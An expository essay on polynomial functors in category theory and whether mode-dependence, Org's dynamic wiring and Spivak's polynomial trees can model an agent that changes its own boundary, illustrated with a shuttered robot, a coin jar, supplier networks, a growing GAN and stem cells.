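# Whether polynomial interface changes capture agents that modify their own boundaries

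## What are polynomial interfaces, and what would it mean for an agent to modify its boundary?

A polynomial functor lists the outputs a system can produce and, for each output, the inputs the system can then receive. It can describe the interface of a computer program, a cell with receptors or a chess player facing an opponent. Polynomial functors, which some computer scientists call containers, belong to category theory, the study of mathematical structures through the maps between them. According to Niu and Spivak's textbook *Polynomial Functors* (2023), which develops the idea into a theory of interaction, it seems to have originated with the mathematician André Joyal.

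A polynomial interface allows the available inputs to change as the system runs, much as an eye stops receiving images when its lid closes. Polynomials are therefore a natural way to describe agents whose contact with the world varies. The claim that they also describe agents that modify their own boundaries is stronger, and judging it requires some definitions, which use little beyond sets and functions.

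### From fixed inputs to polynomials

The simplest case is a device with memory, which automata theorists call a Moore machine. It has a set S of states, a set B of outputs, a set A of inputs and two functions. One function assigns an output to each state, and the other assigns a next state to each combination of a state and an input. At each step the machine shows its current state's output, receives an input and moves to the next state. For example, a lamp with a push-button has "lit" and "dark" as both its states and its outputs, and "press" and "no press" as its inputs. A press switches the lamp from one state to the other.

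In *Poly*, Spivak (2020) writes the interface of such a machine as By^A. The coefficient B is the set of outputs, the exponent A is the set of inputs, and y is a placeholder, like the variable in school algebra. The lamp has two outputs and two inputs, so its interface is 2y^2.

An interface with a single term, By^A, offers the same inputs whatever the machine is doing. Niu and Spivak build a file-reader as a Moore machine and point out that a user can still tell it to continue when it has finished, or hand it a new passage while it is busy with the old one. They solve this problem by summing several terms with different exponents. In one of their examples, a coin jar accepts a penny, nickel, dime or quarter when its slot is open, and nothing when the slot is closed. Its interface is y^4 + y^0, or y^4 + 1, since anything to the power zero is one.

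In general, a polynomial is a sum p = Σ y^{p[i]} with one term for each *position* i, which is a possible output or configuration of the system. The elements of the set p[i] are the *directions* at i, the inputs the system can receive there. A *mode* is one term of the sum, a position together with its directions. "Interface" always means the whole polynomial, so the coin jar has two modes but one interface.

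Substituting 1 for y turns every term into 1, so p(1) counts the positions, and mathematicians also write p(1) for the set of positions itself. Substituting a set X for y gives p(X), the set of all ways to pick a position and attach an element of X to each direction there. *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (2026) gives the example y^2 + y, which turns X into (X × X) + X. An element of this set is either the first position with two elements of X or the second position with one. The word "functor" refers to this mapping from sets to sets.

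Now let the attached elements be states. Each state of a machine determines which position the machine shows and, for every direction at that position, which state comes next. Together, these are exactly an element of p(S), where S is the set of states. A system on the interface p is therefore a set S with a function S → p(S), called a p-coalgebra. When p = By^A, this is a Moore machine.

In this definition, the available inputs depend on the position, not on the hidden state. Niu and Spivak defend this choice on philosophical grounds, arguing that a position should contain everything an outside observer could perceive about the system. An observer could detect a change in the available inputs, so the position must change too. If only the hidden state changed, the observer would have no reason to treat the system differently. A system in this framework therefore cannot gain a new sensor without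 an observable change in its position.

### A robot with a shutter

Consider a robot with one camera behind a shutter, and three positions. When it opens the shutter, the camera delivers one of four images: light on the left, light on the right, light on both sides, or darkness. When it tries to fit a second camera with its arm, it learns whether the attempt succeeded or failed. When it shuts the shutter, it receives a single trivial input, a tick of the clock that carries no information. Its interface is

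p = y^4 + y^2 + y.

Each exponent is the number of inputs possible at one moment, not the number of sensors. The single camera contributes y^4 because it can deliver four different images.

To specify a two-state system with this interface, a designer chooses an element of p(2) for each state. Substituting 2 for y gives p(2) = 16 + 4 + 2 = 22. There are 16 ways to open the shutter and decide which of the two states follows each of the four images, 4 ways to try the second camera and decide what follows success and what follows failure, and 2 ways to shut the shutter and decide what follows the tick. The choices for the two states are independent, so the interface allows 22² = 484 different systems. The same rule gives 8² = 64 for the lamp's interface, which matches a direct count of four possible output functions times sixteen possible next-state functions.

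One of the 484 systems is a robot that blinks. In its first state the shutter is open, and the robot stays in that state unless light comes from both sides, which sends it to the second state. There it closes the shutter, and it returns to the first state on the next tick. Without the middle term, a designer has 18 choices for each of the two states, so 324 of the 484 systems never try to fit a camera. None of the 484 uses all three positions, because that takes at least three states.

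### Connecting interfaces

A map of polynomials describes how one interface is wired into another. A map from p to q sends each position of p forward to a position of q, and sends the directions at that position of q back to directions at the original position of p. Positions map forward because they represent outputs, which travel outward, while directions map back because they represent inputs, which travel inward.

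Niu and Spivak illustrate this with the owner of the coin jar, who may be needy, greedy or content. The forward half of the map sends each mood to a state of the jar, which is open when the owner is needy or greedy and closed when the owner is content. The backward half sends each coin to one of the owner's options. A needy owner spends a penny and saves anything larger, while a greedy owner asks for more on receiving a penny or a nickel and accepts a dime or a quarter. There is no map from the jar to the owner, because it would have to send the options of some mood back to directions of the closed jar, and every mood has at least two options while the closed jar has no directions.

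Niu and Spivak also define a system on p as a map, from Sy^S to p. Its forward half gives each state its position, and its backward half gives the next states. By their counting rule, there are again 484 maps from 2y^2 to the robot's interface.

To set two systems side by side, one takes the tensor product ⊗ of their interfaces. Positions multiply and directions multiply, because the pair shows two positions at once and receives two inputs at once. For the robot and the coin jar,

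(y^4 + y^2 + y) ⊗ (y^4 + 1) = y^16 + y^8 + y^4 + 3.

The 3 at the end comes from the three positions in which the jar is closed. A closed jar has no possible input, so the pair has none either, and the robot halts along with the jar. This is why the robot with its shutter down gets a trivial input, y, rather than y^0. With y^0, closing the shutter would freeze everything beside the robot.

A wiring diagram is a map from the tensor product of the inner interfaces to an outer one. Spivak's example in *Poly* is a plant, such as a power plant, with its controller. The controller has interface By^C, the plant has Cy^{AB}, and the whole system has Cy^A. The plant sends its output C to the outside world and to the controller, and it receives the outside input A and the controller's output B. Rewiring means that the map connecting the interfaces changes over time while the interfaces stay fixed.

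### Four ways to modify a boundary

At least four different things could count as the robot modifying its own boundary.

(a) *The robot opens or shuts its shutter.* Opening it raises the number of possible inputs from one to four, and shutting it returns the number to one. Both modes are terms of p, and the blinking robot moves between them with only two states.

(b) *It fits a second camera and gains new inputs.* With two cameras of four images each, an open robot could receive 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of images. The interface p has a mode for trying to fit the camera but none with sixteen directions, so even after fitting it, the robot can choose only from the old modes. Spivak (2026), in *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties*, mentions comparable changes in a damaged sensor that loses an input channel and an organism that gains a prosthetic limb. He models these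 changes with polynomial trees, which are branching plans of interfaces in which each output and input together determine the next interface.

(c) *Its arm short-circuits its own controller.* Suppose the arm, while fitting the camera, touches two contacts on the circuit board that runs the robot. The damage changes the rule that takes the robot from states to positions and next states, rather than arriving as an image or a report of success or failure. In a system on p, that rule is the function S → p(S), and the definition supplies one such function for the whole run.

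(d) *It moves part of its memory to an external drive.* Suppose it moves one bit, and at every step it writes a bit to the drive and reads one back. If the drive counts as part of the robot, the interface is still p. If the drive counts as part of the environment, writing is an output and reading is an input, and the interface becomes p ⊗ 2y^2 = 2y^8 + 2y^4 + 2y^2. The hardware and its behavior are the same under both descriptions. Philosophers of mind face the same difficulty. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* proposes to resolve it with Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that, once known, make the inside statistically independent of the outside. By that criterion, the boundary of a mind sometimes includes items in the environment.

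### The Cartesian boundary

The short-circuit and the external drive both call into question an assumption that most models of agents make without stating it, which is that the agent has a Cartesian boundary. This is a division between agent and environment, fixed at the start, that only designated inputs and outputs can cross. Yudkowsky, in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, gives two events that would violate it: the agent eats a psychedelic mushroom that changes how it thinks, or it drops an anvil on its own head. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised model of a learning agent, has such a boundary. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI's actions respond to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Researchers on embedded agency doubt that real agents are like this. An embedded agent is part of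 the world it acts on and can be changed by it. It is also made of the same stuff as that world, as a human is; Yudkowsky observes in *Cartesian agent* that the atoms inside a human are of the same type as those outside. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast a video-game player, who sees only through the screen and acts only through the controller, with an agent inside the environment it is trying to optimise, which has no well-defined input and output channels. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* keeps the division between agent and environment but treats it as one way of dividing up the world, not as a basic feature of it.

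A system on a polynomial interface has a Cartesian boundary by definition, because it outputs positions, receives directions as inputs, and exchanges nothing else with its environment. The inputs it can receive may depend on its output, and newer models also let the wiring and even the interface change. But the modeler still fixes in advance which interfaces are possible and specifies where the system ends. Under those two conditions, can a change of interface count as an agent modifying its own boundary?

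## What changes, and what stays fixed, when a system switches modes or rewires itself?

The robot's shutter is a simple case of mode-dependence, in which a system's current position determines which inputs it can receive. Positions can also determine how signals travel between systems. In later models, the wiring has a state, so past signals change the connections. All three mechanisms make systems appear to change how they connect to the world, but each keeps something fixed.

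### Switching modes

Mode-dependence predates its polynomial form. *Nesting of dynamical systems and mode-dependent networks* (Spivak and Tan, 2015) starts with boxes that have input and output ports, and wiring diagrams that join them inside a larger box. Each inner input port receives its signal from an input port of the larger box or an output port of an inner box. An ordinary wiring diagram is fixed, so to let it change, Spivak and Tan gave each box a set of modes and a function that assigns a list of ports to each mode. Another function, the event map, assigns a wiring diagram to each combination of the inner boxes' modes.

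The network then runs in a loop. Each inner box produces an output from its state, and the wires carry these outputs and any outside input to their destinations. Each box then updates its state using what it receives. The new state determines the box's mode, and the modes determine the ports and wires for the next step.

Spivak and Tan's running example is a nerve cell in the retina, which can be at rest, firing or recovering. The cell stores a number a, its adaptation to light. At rest it receives a light level x between 0 and 1, and it fires if x − a reaches a threshold. Firing adds x/β to a, where β is a constant greater than 1, and at all other steps the model divides a by β. While the cell fires or recovers, it has no light input. It passes from firing to recovering and then to rest.

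Spivak and Tan then assemble many cells into an eye and make it blink. One option is to store "open" or "shut" in the eye's own state and shut the eye when enough cells fire. They see reasons to put the decision in a separate box instead, which represents the part of the brainstem that controls the blink reflex. Real eyes do not compute their own blinks, and a modeler can change a system's behavior more easily by moving wires than by rewriting the eye's update rule. In this version, the eye needs a new input port to receive the brainstem's signal. Nothing in the running model produces that port; Spivak and Tan add it when they replace one model with the next.

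In his talk notes *Mode dependent dynamical systems and polynomial functors*, Spivak (2020) calls the category theory of the earlier paper "a bit ad hoc". Polynomials make it shorter. If a box has output set B_m and input set A_m in mode m, its interface is the sum of the terms B_m y^{A_m} over all m. The meaning of "mode" shifts slightly in this translation, because what Spivak and Tan count as one mode may be many in the polynomial. A mode with ten possible outputs contributes ten positions, each with its own set of directions.

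Spivak's talk notes contain a complete machine of this kind, an adder with the interface y^{ℕℕ} + y + ℕy, where ℕ is the set of natural numbers. The first term is for input, the second for work in progress and the third for output. The adder receives more than a clock tick only in the first. When ready, it accepts two numbers (m, n). While m is above zero, it is busy, and at each tick it subtracts one from m and adds one to n. When m reaches zero, it outputs n and becomes ready again. Given 2 and 3, it passes through (2, 3), (1, 4) and (0, 5) and outputs 5. The cycle takes m + 2 steps. Nobody can give the adder new numbers while it is busy, which was the problem with Niu and Spivak's file-reader.

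A change of mode can look like a large change in an agent even though the polynomial stays the same. Spivak's research proposal *Functorial Dynamics and Interaction* describes a world called Lineland, whose positions are the real numbers. Inhabitants can only hear at negative numbers, but can both hear and see from zero upward. An inhabitant that walks from −1 to 1 therefore gains sight by moving from one term of the polynomial to another. The polynomial already specified what anyone at 1 could perceive.

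When a system switches modes, its position changes, as do the inputs available there and, in Spivak and Tan's networks, the wires. The system keeps the same list of possible positions, the same inputs for each position and the same functions for computing the next state.

### A company that picks its supplier

Wiring can also change while every system keeps the same number of possible inputs. Spivak's proposal lists everyday cases, such as a phone that connects to 4G or to wifi and a company that switches suppliers. In *Poly*, Spivak writes the company's situation as a single map of polynomials:

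2y^W ⊗ Wy ⊗ Wy → y.

The company, 2y^W, has two positions, "order from supplier 1" and "order from supplier 2". At either position it receives an element of W. Each supplier, Wy, outputs an element of W and receives a tick. The y on the right is the outer interface, which has one position and one direction, so the whole system receives only the tick of the clock.

Let W have two elements, a sound part and a faulty part. The tensor product on the left then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 positions with 2 directions each, so it equals 8y^2. The map must send all eight positions to the single position of y, so the only choice is how to send directions back. For each of the eight positions, the map must specify which of the two parts reaches the company. Under Spivak's supplier rule, the eight choices are as follows.

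| Supplier 1 sends | Supplier 2 sends | Company receives if it orders from 1 | Company receives if it orders from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | sound | sound | sound |
| sound | faulty | sound | faulty |
| faulty | sound | faulty | sound |
| faulty | faulty | faulty | faulty |

As a formula, the rule takes (k, w₁, w₂) to w_k, where k is the company's order. Each way of filling the eight cells in the last two columns gives a map, so there are 2^8 = 256 maps.

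Few of the 256 are recognisable supply arrangements. In 16 of them the two columns are identical, so the order makes no difference. Only four deliver one supplier's part unaltered in each column. Two of these each use a single supplier whatever the order, one is the supplier rule, and one sends every order to the wrong supplier. Another of the 256 delivers a sound part in every cell, even when both suppliers have sent faulty ones. Maps of polynomials can thus transform signals as well as carry them. Spivak notes in his 2026 paper that ordinary wiring diagrams correspond only to the maps that copy and discard values.

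The supplier rule is a single map that stays fixed for the whole run. The company's source of parts changes because the company's order is one of the function's arguments. If rewiring means changing *which* map connects the interfaces, a company that switches suppliers in this model is using a mode-dependent map, not rewiring anything. The route a part takes varies from step to step, but the interfaces of the company and its suppliers stay fixed, as does the number of suppliers. A third supplier would require another factor Wy on the left and a third position for the company.

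The same construction can give the robot some use of its second camera. We can model each camera as a separate system with the interface 4y, which outputs one of four images, and give the robot two open positions, one for each camera. This is the supplier map with a four-element W. The robot can then look through either the old camera or the new one. A different map could combine the two images into one of the original four, for instance by reporting light on the left whenever either camera detects it. But every open position still has four directions, so the robot cannot receive everything that both cameras deliver.

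### Wiring with a memory

Suppose supplier 2 sends a faulty part and the network bars that supplier from then on. The supplier rule cannot express this, because it depends only on the current order and the parts now on offer. The company could remember the incident and stop ordering from supplier 2, but then the memory would be part of the company. For the network itself to bar the supplier, the wiring needs its own state.

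*Building dynamic structures* (Jarvis, 2024) gives a small example with two systems. The first has the interface Ay^B, so it outputs an element of A and receives an element of B. The second has the interface B²y^C, so it outputs two elements of B at once. Either of those elements can be the first system's input, so there are two possible arrangements. Jarvis assigns one arrangement to each of two states. What she calls a dynamic arrangement consists of this assignment and an update function, which computes the next state from what has flowed through the system.

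To say this for arbitrary interfaces, mathematicians need an object that contains all the wirings from p to q. Spivak (2021) uses the *internal hom*, which is itself a polynomial:

[p, q] = Σ_{φ: p → q} y^{Σ_{i ∈ p(1)} q[φ(i)]}.

Its positions are the maps φ from p to q, which are all the ways of wiring p into q. A direction at φ is a pair (i, e), where i is a position of the inner interface p and e is an outer input possible at the position φ(i) of q. This pair accounts for everything that flows in one step, because φ turns i into the outer output and e into an input at i.

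For the company and its suppliers, the inner interface is 8y^2 and the outer one is y. There are 256 maps from the inner interface to the outer one. At each map, a direction pairs one of the eight inner positions with the single outer tick, so the internal hom is 256y^8.

A [p, q]-coalgebra is a set of states S with a function S → [p, q](S). In the usual reading, this function assigns each state a position of [p, q], which is a wiring, and a next state for every direction at that position. In *Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories*, Shapiro and Spivak (2022) call the wiring the state's action and the choice of next states its update. They call the coalgebra static if every state always leads back to itself.

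The ban on a bad supplier needs three states. In the state "both approved", the wiring is the supplier rule. If the part that reaches the company is sound, which happens in four of the eight cases, the state stays the same. If the part is faulty, the network moves to "only supplier 2" or "only supplier 1", whichever excludes the supplier that sent it. In those two states, the wiring delivers the approved supplier's part no matter what the company orders, and the network stays in its current state for all eight directions. A designer with three states can choose among 256 wirings and one of three successors for each of the eight directions, which makes 256 × 3^8 = 1,679,616 options per state.

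After the ban, the company can still output "order from supplier 2", but that order no longer has any effect. The company keeps the same two positions and the same two possible inputs. The state that records the ban belongs to the coalgebra that connects the systems, not to the company. Spivak compares this coalgebra to an officer in charge of an organization, who observes what the employees do and how the world responds, then rearranges the lines of communication. The systems in the boxes therefore influence their own wiring only through their outputs, and only as the coalgebra's update rule allows. In the limiting case, such as a logic gate or an adder circuit, the coalgebra has only one state, so the wiring is permanent.

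### Org and its examples

These coalgebras compose. If one with states S wires p into q, and another with states T wires q into r, then together they wire p into r with states S × T. The coalgebras are the morphisms of a structure called Org, whose objects are polynomials. Org is a bicategory, so it also has maps between its morphisms. Spivak introduced an early form in 2021 as Sys, and *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* renames it ℙC.

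A system on p, meaning a p-coalgebra, is also a morphism from y to p in Org, because [y, p] is the same polynomial as p up to relabeling. A modeler can therefore compose a system with the changing wiring around it and get an ordinary system on the outer interface, whose states combine those of the system and the wiring. Seen from outside, a network that rewires itself is a system whose state changes while its polynomial stays fixed. Whether any of those changes count as rewiring depends on which boxes the modeler has drawn inside.

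Shapiro and Spivak use Org to define dynamic categories. A category consists of objects and arrows that compose. In a dynamic category, each object has a polynomial, and the arrows from one object to another are the states of a coalgebra between their polynomials. One arrow can then turn into another in response to what flows along it. Updating a composite arrow must give the same result as updating its parts and then composing them. In the variants they work out in detail, an arrow can have several objects on one or both sides.

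Their prediction market is one such variant. Each of its N members outputs a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes and then receives the outcome that occurs. The market's state is a distribution of trust over the members. Each state's wiring averages the members' forecasts, weighted by trust, and passes the outcome back to every member. The update multiplies each member's trust by the probability that member gave to the actual outcome, then rescales the trust values to sum to one.

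If two equally trusted forecasters put the chance of rain at 0.8 and 0.4, the market's forecast is 0.6. If it rains, their trust values become 0.4/0.6 and 0.2/0.6, or two thirds and one third. If both repeat their forecasts the next day, the market puts the chance of rain at about 0.67, because the same two people are now connected to it in a new way. Shapiro and Spivak require every forecaster to give every outcome a probability above zero, partly so that no one loses their reputation for good. As a result, a member's influence can shrink, but the market never disconnects anyone. It never admits anyone either, because the number of forecasters, N, stays the same through every update.

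The other example is gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The interface has a position for every real number, and its directions are feedback values. A state consists of a parameter count M, a differentiable function f, and a list p of M parameter values. The wiring runs inputs forward through f with the current parameters and sends feedback backward through the derivative of f. The update moves p a small step in the direction the feedback indicates.

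Suppose a network has one parameter p and computes f(p, x) = px. If p = 1, x = 2 and the correct answer is 3, the output is 2 and the feedback is 1. The derivative with respect to p is x, so a step size of 0.1 raises p by 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2, to 1.2. The next output is 2.4, which is closer to 3. The derivative with respect to x is the original p, so the value sent back to whatever supplied x is 1. Shapiro and Spivak state that only the values of the parameters change. M and f stay fixed, so the network learns without gaining a parameter or replacing its architecture. Jarvis describes a more general construction in which each update also replaces only the chosen parameter and keeps the parameter space and the parameterized function.

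Org lets the map between p and q vary with the history of the interaction, which neither mode switching nor the supplier rule could do. It keeps p and q fixed, and therefore also the set of possible wirings, because p and q determine the positions of [p, q]. The function S → [p, q](S) is fixed too. Spivak notes in 2026 that Org applies the same function at every step, whereas his newer framework allows a different one after each interaction.

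As long as the interfaces stay fixed, letting the rules change produces no new behavior. A rule that is due to change at noon is equivalent to an unchanging rule with a clock in its state. More generally, a state can be a complete tree of future wirings, with a branch for everything that might flow at each step. Shapiro and Spivak describe a coalgebra whose states are exactly these trees. It can reproduce any schedule of changing rules, but its set of states is very large and has to be specified beforehand.

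### Two meanings of "interface"

The inputs and outputs open to a system at a given moment depend on its active mode, but its whole polynomial, with all its modes, can stay fixed. Spivak and Tan use the name "interface function" for the rule that assigns ports to each mode, so for them a system's interface varies with its mode. In his 2020 talk notes, Spivak likewise describes "a machine that changes its inputs and outputs based on its state". His 2026 statement about Org, that "each system's interface remains fixed throughout the interaction", is compatible with these earlier descriptions because it concerns the whole polynomial.

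St. Clere Smithe (2021), in *Some Notions of (Open) Dynamical System on Polynomial Interfaces*, calls a position a system's *shape* and the whole polynomial its *phenotype*. A hedgehog that rolls into a ball changes its shape, and signals that could have reached its soft underbelly no longer can. Its phenotype stays the same, because the hedgehog was always able to roll up.

The blinking robot changes its interface whenever it closes the shutter in the older usage, but in the 2026 usage, which matches the definition of an interface as the whole polynomial, it keeps the interface y^4 + y^2 + y for as long as it runs. Reading the older statements in the newer sense would lead someone to greatly overestimate what mode-dependence does. Org cannot replace the whole polynomial either, which is why Spivak developed polynomial trees.

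### Where this leaves the robot

Of the robot's four changes, these mechanisms fully cover only the shutter, which needs neither a new map nor a wiring with memory.

The second camera remains out of reach, because none of the mechanisms adds a position with sixteen directions to p.

The short-circuit is less clear-cut because the answer depends on how finely the modeler divides the robot. If the arm and the controller are separate boxes, and the accident only sends the arm's output into one of the controller's existing inputs, Org can represent it as a change of wiring. If the accident damages how the controller computes its next state, it changes a function that Org takes as given.

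A wiring with memory can connect the robot to the external drive halfway through a run and disconnect it later. But the drive has to be one of the boxes from the start, and the coalgebra is the same whether the modeler regards that box as part of the robot or part of its surroundings.

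## Can an interface be replaced by a different one during interaction?

Modeling the robot's second camera requires an interface that can be replaced. In his February 2026 paper on changing interfaces, Spivak provides one by replacing each polynomial with a polynomial tree. Each node of the tree holds a polynomial and has a branch for every combination of an output and an input. A round of interaction selects one branch, and the polynomial at its end is the interface for the next round.

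### From lists of numbers to trees

To define the set of all such trees, Spivak starts with a universe, a collection of set sizes from which every interface must be built. The universe must contain the size 1, and sums and products of its sizes must stay inside it. The finite sizes 0, 1, 2 and so on meet these conditions. The universe polynomial u has one term for each size, so in the finite case

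u = 1 + y + y^2 + y^3 + …

Substituting a set X for y gives the set of all finite lists of elements of X, because choosing the term y^N and assigning an element of X to each of its N directions produces a list of length N.

Spivak then substitutes u into itself to get u ◁ u. Its positions are the elements of u(u(1)), and since u(1) is the set of sizes, these are lists of whole numbers. Each list encodes a polynomial. The list's length is the number of positions, and its entries are the numbers of directions at those positions. The list [4, 2, 1] encodes the robot's interface y^4 + y^2 + y, [4, 0] encodes the coin jar's y^4 + 1, and [2, 2] encodes the lamp's 2y^2. The empty list encodes 0, the polynomial with no positions.

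Each direction of u ◁ u at a list pairs a position of the encoded polynomial with a direction at that position. For [4, 2, 1] there are 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 pairs: four images, two reports from the arm and one tick. A position of u ◁ u is therefore a whole interface, and its directions are the ways one round with that interface can go.

A coalgebra for u ◁ u is a set of states with a polynomial for each state and a next state for each possible round. One can unfold any state into a tree by writing down its polynomial, drawing a branch for each round, and repeating the process at the end of every branch. The set of all polynomial trees is itself such a coalgebra, whose function takes a tree to its root polynomial and the tree that follows each round. It is the terminal coalgebra, which means that every other (u ◁ u)-coalgebra maps into it in exactly one way, by unfolding. Most branches never end,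 and those that do stop at a node with no directions, such as 0 or 1.

The next interface thus depends only on the outputs and inputs so far. Computer scientists had used the same rule for program interfaces. Hancock and Hyvernat (2009), in *Programming interfaces and basic topology*, describe an interface by its states, the commands a user can issue in each state, the possible responses to each command, and the next state for each response. They credit the structure mainly to Petersson and Synek. One of their examples is a cash machine, whose interface state is the balance as the customer sees it. Anyone who knows the starting state and the full record of commands and responses can compute the current state of the interface, however complicated the machine is inside. When the commands and responses have sizes in the universe, this structure is a (u ◁ u)-coalgebra.

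For the robot, this means that an observer who has followed every round knows how many cameras it has.

### The second camera

The robot's tree has the old interface y^4 + y^2 + y at its root. Six of the seven possible rounds lead back to the same tree: the four images, the tick and the failed attempt to fit a camera. The seventh round, "fit, success", leads to a tree with the interface

(y^4 + y) ⊗ (y^4 + y) = y^16 + 2y^4 + y

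at every node. Each factor is a camera with its own shutter. The term y^16 is for both shutters open, 2y^4 for one open and y for both shut. The term y^2 has disappeared, so this robot cannot try to fit a third camera, though a modeler could write a tree in which it can.

The tree is infinite, but a coalgebra with two states, "one camera" and "two cameras", generates it. The robot can choose to output "fit", but the attempt may fail, so the next interface also depends on the environment.

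Polynomial trees can therefore represent the second of the robot's four changes. However, the modeler still had to write y^16 + 2y^4 + y into the tree before the first round. This leaves open whether the fixed universe is a defect and whether one larger polynomial could do the same job.

### A fresh wiring at every node

When interfaces change, the wiring between them has to change too. A map from a tree p to a tree q starts with an ordinary map between their root polynomials. After each round, it supplies a map between the next two polynomials, and so on along every path. Each of these maps sends every position of the first polynomial to a position of the second, and every direction at that second position back to a direction at the original position.

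Hyvernat's *Interaction Systems and Linear Logic* (2009) uses the same alternation of "for every" and "there is" to define when one game can simulate another. His simulation is a relation between the states of the two games, and it requires only that suitable moves exist. Spivak's map specifies which moves to use, so it can serve as a wiring.

Spivak's example is a client logging in to a server. Positions are the messages the client can send, and directions are the server's replies. At first the interface is y^2 + 1. The client can log in, which succeeds or fails, or quit, which ends the exchange. A failed login leads back to y^2 + 1. A successful one leads to

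String·y^String + String·y^Int + 1.

The client can now send a query and receive text, write text and receive a whole-number status code, or log out. If strings can have any length, there are infinitely many, so this example needs a universe that includes an infinite size.

Spivak compares this use of trees to session types, which specify the order of messages in a protocol. *Session Coalgebras* (2020) also describes protocols using coalgebras of a polynomial functor, with the coalgebra's states as the protocol's states.

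A read-only client has only String·y^String + 1 after login. Spivak constructs a map from its tree to the full protocol. The wiring is the identity before login. After login, it sends each query to the same query and logout to logout, and it never uses the write command.

A map in the opposite direction also exists if writing leaves the session open. It turns every write into a query and converts the returned text into a status code, for instance by always reporting success. The client then receives a success code for its write, although the server has stored nothing. A map of trees guarantees that each reply has a form the client can receive at that point in the conversation, but not that the reply is true.

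Polynomial trees and their maps form a category, which Spivak calls PolyTr. Maps compose node by node. The tensor product multiplies the two root polynomials and then does the same for whichever trees follow. The category also has an internal hom, a tree that contains all the wirings between two trees.

PolyTr lacks the categorical products that exist for fixed interfaces. For polynomials p and q, the product p × q is the interface of a system that shows a position of each and receives an input through only one of them per round. PolyTr has no such products because an input through the first interface may change the system behind both, and the map to the second interface contains no wiring for the changed system.

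### Adding states

A map in PolyTr specifies a wiring for every possible history, which is usually too much to write down. OrgTr, the tree version of Org, specifies wirings by state instead. Its objects are polynomial trees. A morphism from p to q consists of a state set S and, at every node, a rule that gives each state a wiring and, for everything that might flow through that wiring, a next state. With a single state, this is a map in PolyTr. As in Org, composing two morphisms takes the product of their state sets.

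Spivak recovers the older theory with constant trees, which repeat one polynomial at every node. If the trees p and q are constant, every coalgebra that Org allows between their polynomials becomes a morphism in OrgTr that applies the same rule at every node. The embedding is fully faithful on these coalgebras, so it neither loses nor adds structure-preserving maps between them.

Constant trees also show that two systems with the same current interface can have different possible interfaces later. The constant tree on y^4 + y describes a camera that can open or shut in every round. Spivak notes that adding the constant trees on y^4 and y gives a different tree with the same root. A camera with that tree chooses only once whether to be open or shut, so if it starts open, it has the interface y^4 forever.

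A system on a tree q is a morphism in OrgTr from the constant tree on y to q. For a robot with two internal states, a designer has 22 options per state at each node where the robot has one camera, and 2^16 + 2 × 2^4 + 2 = 65,570 options per state where it has two.

However, the number of states does not increase, because OrgTr uses the same set S at every node. The robot with two cameras can respond to sixteen pairs of images but can still remember only one bit. A designer who wants the robot to gain memory along with a second camera must include the extra states from the start.

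### An image generator that grows

Spivak's most detailed example comes from machine learning. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Karras, Aila and colleagues trained both networks at low resolution first, then added layers for finer detail (*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, 2017). This made training faster and more stable, and the images of faces reached 1024 × 1024 pixels.

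In Spivak's model, an image with N pixels is a position made of N real numbers, and a direction is a list of N feedback values, one per pixel. If the first grayscale images measure 4 × 4, the generator outputs 16 numbers and receives 16 back. At 8 × 8, it outputs and receives 64. The feedback also determines when the interface changes. The resolution stays the same while the overall size of the feedback is above a threshold ε. When the size is ε or below, the tree moves to a node with the next resolution, on the assumption that the network has learned what it can from the current one. At the highest resolution, the tree becomes constant.

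The generator is a morphism from a constant tree, which supplies random vectors, to the growing tree of images. The discriminator is a morphism from the growing tree to a constant tree with a single real-valued channel. Both networks must follow the same growing tree, so they change resolution in the same round. Their composite is a morphism between constant trees, so only the interface between the two networks grows, and the interface of the whole system stays fixed.

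Karras and colleagues enlarged their images on a fixed schedule. Spivak represents this schedule by a tree whose next interface does not depend on the feedback. He suggests his adaptive version could save computation and prevent growth before the network is ready, but he calls the example speculative and says he has not implemented it.

The rule would probably need changes in practice. As written, a single small feedback vector raises the resolution permanently, though a longer tree could wait for several small values in a row. Feedback can also shrink because the discriminator has become so good that the generator learns little from it, which is a poor time to make the task harder. Karras and colleagues added layers during training, whereas Spivak's generator has a fixed set of parameter settings as its states, which must include from the start every setting used at the highest resolution.

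Engineers have working methods for growing a network in response to its training. *CAGE-NAS* (2026) lists several, including one that uses the risk of poor fit to decide when to grow. *Neuron-Level Architecture Growth* (2026) tests another on networks that decode recordings of brain activity. Every five passes through the training data, the procedure proposes new neurons and, if there is enough data, tries them on examples it did not use to construct them. The network grows only if the search finds an improvement, so a run of 200 passes can end without growth at any of its 39 opportunities. Here the signal for growth comes from a search over many examples, not from one feedback vector.

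If the modeler draws one box around this decoder, its interface never changes, because the recordings that enter it and the predictions that leave it keep the same form. If each layer has its own box, the interface between two layers grows with every added neuron, much as it does between Spivak's generator and discriminator.

OrgTr has seen little use so far. Spivak leaves it to future work to find relevant examples of categories built on it, similar to the dynamic categories that he and Shapiro built on Org. *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics*, which followed in June 2026, turns neural networks into explicit state machines but uses the older theory, in which interfaces are fixed.

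### An organ made of cells

A stem cell in Spivak's paper releases a growth factor and has three receptors that each detect the concentration of a signaling molecule. With two concentration levels, low and high, the cell has 2 outputs and 2^3 = 8 inputs, so its interface is 2y^8. A high signal at the first receptor may turn the cell into a neuron, which has one receptor and the interface 2y^2. A high signal at the second leaves the interface unchanged, and a high signal at the third kills the cell.

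Spivak does not specify what happens when several signals are high at once. If the third receptor takes priority, followed by the first, four of the eight inputs kill the cell, two turn it into a neuron, and two leave it a stem cell, regardless of what the cell is releasing.

Three stem cells side by side have the interface 8y^512, since 2^3 = 8 and 8^3 = 512. When one becomes a neuron, the interface becomes

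2y^2 ⊗ 2y^8 ⊗ 2y^8 = 8y^128.

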